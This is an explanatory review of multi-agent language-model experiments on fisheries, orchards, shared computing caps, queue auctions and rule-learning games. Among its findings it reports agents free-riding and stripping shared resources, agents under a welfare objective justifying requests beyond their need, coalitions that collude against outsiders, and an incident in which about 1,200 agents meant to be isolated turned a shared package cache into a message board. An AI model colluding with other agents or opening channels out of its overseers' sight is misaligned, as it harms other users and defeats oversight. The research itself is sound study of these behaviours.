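GovSim's agents know how fast the fish multiply. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld this information. Ten villagers fish from a lake with room for 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake. If R fish are left, the stock then grows by

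r × R × (1 − R/300).

The agents see neither formula. They know that they must eat a fixed amount each day and will die if their savings fall below zero. They can also see one another's effort and total payoff. The fish population grows fastest at 150 fish, when it adds 15 fish per round in the "harsh" setting (r = 0.2) and 45 in the "rich" one (r = 0.6). That is 1.5 or 4.5 fish for each villager.

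Agents can learn from others, punish them and vote on a policy. In a preliminary version, simple programmed agents learned by copying a more successful neighbour, and were more likely to do so when the difference in payoff was larger. Language-model agents instead see how others are doing and decide for themselves what to learn from it. After fishing, an agent can punish another villager by reducing their payoff. The paper describes this as costly to the punisher, although its list of parameters sets the cost at zero. Each agent then proposes a community policy in words, the agents vote, and everyone sees the winning text in the next round. The rule is therefore stated, but the agents write it and judge for themselves who has broken it.

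The researchers also gave each agent an initial belief, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"). They tested seven models, with ten runs per condition. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the lake collapsed or a villager starved.

In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than every other model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted only to about round 30. Smaller models often survived longer when they started selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes fished too little and starved. In the harsh lake, larger models lasted longer with altruistic beliefs, and smaller models collapsed early regardless of their beliefs. The best amount of restraint depended on the growth rate, which the agents had to infer.

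To find out which mechanism helped, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, agents' access to each other's results, or both. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| Version | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 16.2 |
| Other agents' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 |

(The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0, assuming equally many runs of each version.)

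The written policy helped, but also showing agents each other's payoffs brought no further benefit on average. Agents may have imitated whoever had recently caught the most. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3. Agents could punish in every version, so these runs don't isolate the effect of punishment.

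Survival and efficiency are again the main outcomes, but Gupta and colleagues also measured convergence in the agents' written beliefs. They turned each final belief into a vector and calculated S, the average similarity between pairs of agents. Claude Sonnet 4's agents had very similar beliefs, yet in the rich lake they didn't survive as long as DeepSeek-R1's. A second score, "alignment", compares each agent's belief with the group's average belief. In a group of N agents it equals √[(1 + (N − 1)S) ÷ N], so within a single run it adds no information beyond S. Despite its name, it doesn't measure compliance with the policy the agents voted for, because the group's average belief is not that policy.

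Agents may also reject rules that would help them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under those that pass. A law can penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws that removed members, but voted them down. Since they had already found a rule that worked, the outcome depended on whether they would accept the sacrifice.

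*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares language models with people in classic experiments. Ten of twelve model populations formed conventions. But the option to pay to punish others, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the researchers could make the comparison. So a model's ability to settle on a convention does not reliably predict whether punishment will help its groups.

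### An orchard where everyone learns to hurry

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also removes conversation and voting. Five copies of a model play the same map for five trials of up to 400 steps each and carry their notes from one trial to the next. The program hides facts about the world, such as which apples are worth most and which regrow fastest. There is no hidden rule about which behaviour to punish, so the study doesn't measure compliance.

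In one of the two games, a version of the 2017 apple game, every team stripped the orchard before the end of every trial. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eight models, learned to wait for apples to regrow, and its orchards lasted longest in the second trial. But from the third trial on, almost all of its agents noted that holding back wasn't worthwhile, and one advised itself to "eat the good ones before rivals do".

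The agents converged on one strategy, and it left the group worse off. They had learned more about the apples, but also that the others wouldn't wait, so it made sense for each of them to hurry.

In the second game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Here copies of the same model became less alike. Guo and colleagues measured the effective number of cleaners,

1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is an agent's share of all the cleaning. It is 5 if everyone does the same amount. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model, but this had two different meanings. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning a lot and kept earning well, so their agents had specialised. In teams of GPT-6 Sol and several other models, total cleaning fell and so did income, which points to free-riding.

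Guo and colleagues also mixed five models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, so the river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the orchard, it stopped limiting how much it picked because the others took whatever it left. With only three runs per model, small differences between models could be due to chance, but every team failed to preserve the orchard.

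### When a displayed limit becomes a target

The 2024 altar displayed a colour that the designers wanted agents to plant. A displayed limit can also become a target unintentionally. In August 2026, Abdullah X tested this in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* by having four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw how much capacity every task needed and what the task was worth, then made one request. If the requests totalled more than 100 units, the program scaled them down proportionally.

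The program counted any request above 30 as 30. The two conditions differed only in whether the agents could see this maximum. The analysis covers agents that needed less than the maximum.

| Agents' objective | Requests for exactly 30, cap hidden | Requests for exactly 30, cap visible | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 2.73 percentage points |
| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 5.47 percentage points |

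Both increases are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 and p = 0.00002). But even in the cell with the most requests for that amount, only 16 of the 256 requests were for it, so the group was far from a monoculture.

Abdullah X relates the effect to anchoring, the tendency of judgements to shift towards a number that has been shown, even an irrelevant one. All four agents see the same number, so their judgements shift towards the same value. A displayed maximum might also prompt agents to protect themselves, because an agent that expects the others to treat the maximum as a target has a reason to do the same. Suppose an agent needs 20 units and expects the other three to ask for 30 each. If it asks for 20, the requests total 110 and it gets 18.2. If it asks for 30, it gets 25.

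The effect was larger under the welfare objective, possibly because a visible cap gave agents a clear limit on what to request. Without any cap, GPT-4.1 Mini asked for no more than it needed when pursuing its own payoff, but for much more when pursuing total welfare. Some agents with the welfare objective, though they were supposed to consider everyone, reasoned that serving the whole system justified asking for more than their own task needed.

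A short instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed brought the count back to 0 of 256 under both objectives. This removed the unwanted convergence, but for GPT-4.1 Mini under the welfare objective, efficiency was still highest when the cap was hidden. Average efficiency, where 1 is best, was 0.83 with no cap, 0.96 with a hidden cap, 0.90 with a visible cap, and 0.93 with a visible cap and the instruction. These figures come from one model, and Abdullah X identified the pattern only after the main analysis.

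The count of requests for exactly 30 is a narrow measure of convergence. It can't measure compliance, because the program enforces the cap whatever agents ask for. The game also lasts only one round, so agents never see whether others asked for the same number.

### Rules that coding agents add to an auction

In *SCARCE* (October 2026), Kumar, Abebe and colleagues gave agents a complete procedure for sharing and studied what the agents added to it. Five coding agents try to rebuild programs from their executable files and documentation. They can run code only on a shared machine, one agent at a time. In the basic set-up, each agent has 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits. The agents bid for a place in the queue, may exchange private messages and then vote on the order. Under their instructions, the order should depend mainly on the bids.

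The agents added rules of their own. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number because every agent could apply that rule without discussion. Another later cited it as the established tie-break. Some pairs agreed to take turns for the rest of a task. Agents also gave up places in return for later favours, and returned those favours even when doing so meant losing an immediate advantage.

The tie-break is closer to Schelling's idea of a focal point than the bright berries of 2020 were, because the agent chose it by considering what the others could work out. It also combines matching and differing, since the agents have to agree on one rule so that each can take a different place in the queue.

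Three language models labelled the behaviour in each round of negotiation. The table gives the percentage of rounds that contained each kind of behaviour for five of the eight models tested.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a rule | 19% | 5% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Trading favours over time | 19% | 18% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
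| Forming a coalition | 14% | 27% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Protecting a reputation | 30% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Two small, cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly relied on familiar scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. Favours, coalitions and concern for reputation all disappeared when GLM-5.3 agents had no lasting memory. This is partly inevitable, since an agent can't return a favour it doesn't remember.

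These percentages measure how often agents negotiated in certain ways, not how far a group converged on one rule or how well it did as a result. Kumar and colleagues say they haven't established whether the added rules improve collective outcomes. Some of those rules clearly hurt outsiders, as when coalition members favoured one another over agents with similar needs. Some arrangements later gave way to bidding wars.

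Compliance is hard even to define here. An agent that honours a private deal may depart from the bids it was told to follow. One agent with a higher bid gave up first place to a rival with a near deadline, which was considerate but departed from the auction's order. Kumar and colleagues compare standing agreements to take turns with bid rotation, a form of collusion. They also cite an incident outside experiments, at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation turned a shared package cache into a message board and invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO.

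### Discovering a rule and being told it

In NormGym, Li and colleagues' test of invented rules, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%. When Claude Opus 5 had to discover the rule, it reached 95.7% of its goals but succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, so most of its failures came from breaking the rule rather than from getting lost or running out of time.

Success depended on the kind of rule. Opus 5 succeeded in 69.4% of episodes when the rule restricted where agents could go and 66.7% when it governed how they queued, but only 30.3% when it determined who could use a contested seat or door. This last kind is the most like a rule for sharing a resource. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 48.5% of these episodes. Even when told the rule, it still had to apply it while other agents kept moving, and it succeeded in only 84.8% of episodes.

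The models' beliefs about the rule improved mainly in the first 50 of the 200 learning steps. After that, the models kept breaking the rule without learning much more. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents mustn't come within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but dropped this belief only after receiving a penalty itself. People who tried the game said they relied more on watching others. Counting only the best human result for each rule, the average was 88.0%.

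NormGym measures compliance together with task success. It can't measure convergence, because the other agents are scripted and don't adapt to the newcomer. A group of language models that had to develop and enforce a rule together might do better or worse than these scores suggest.

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners from scratch, separately for each rule, for a million steps. The better version succeeded in 12.7% of episodes, but in only 2.0% when they moved it to an unfamiliar layout. Opus 5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes in unfamiliar layouts after its 200 steps. Some berry experiments train for a billion steps, so longer training might narrow the gap in the familiar layout. But the reinforcement learners had mostly learned how to move around one layout, while the language model could write down the rule and use it in a new one.
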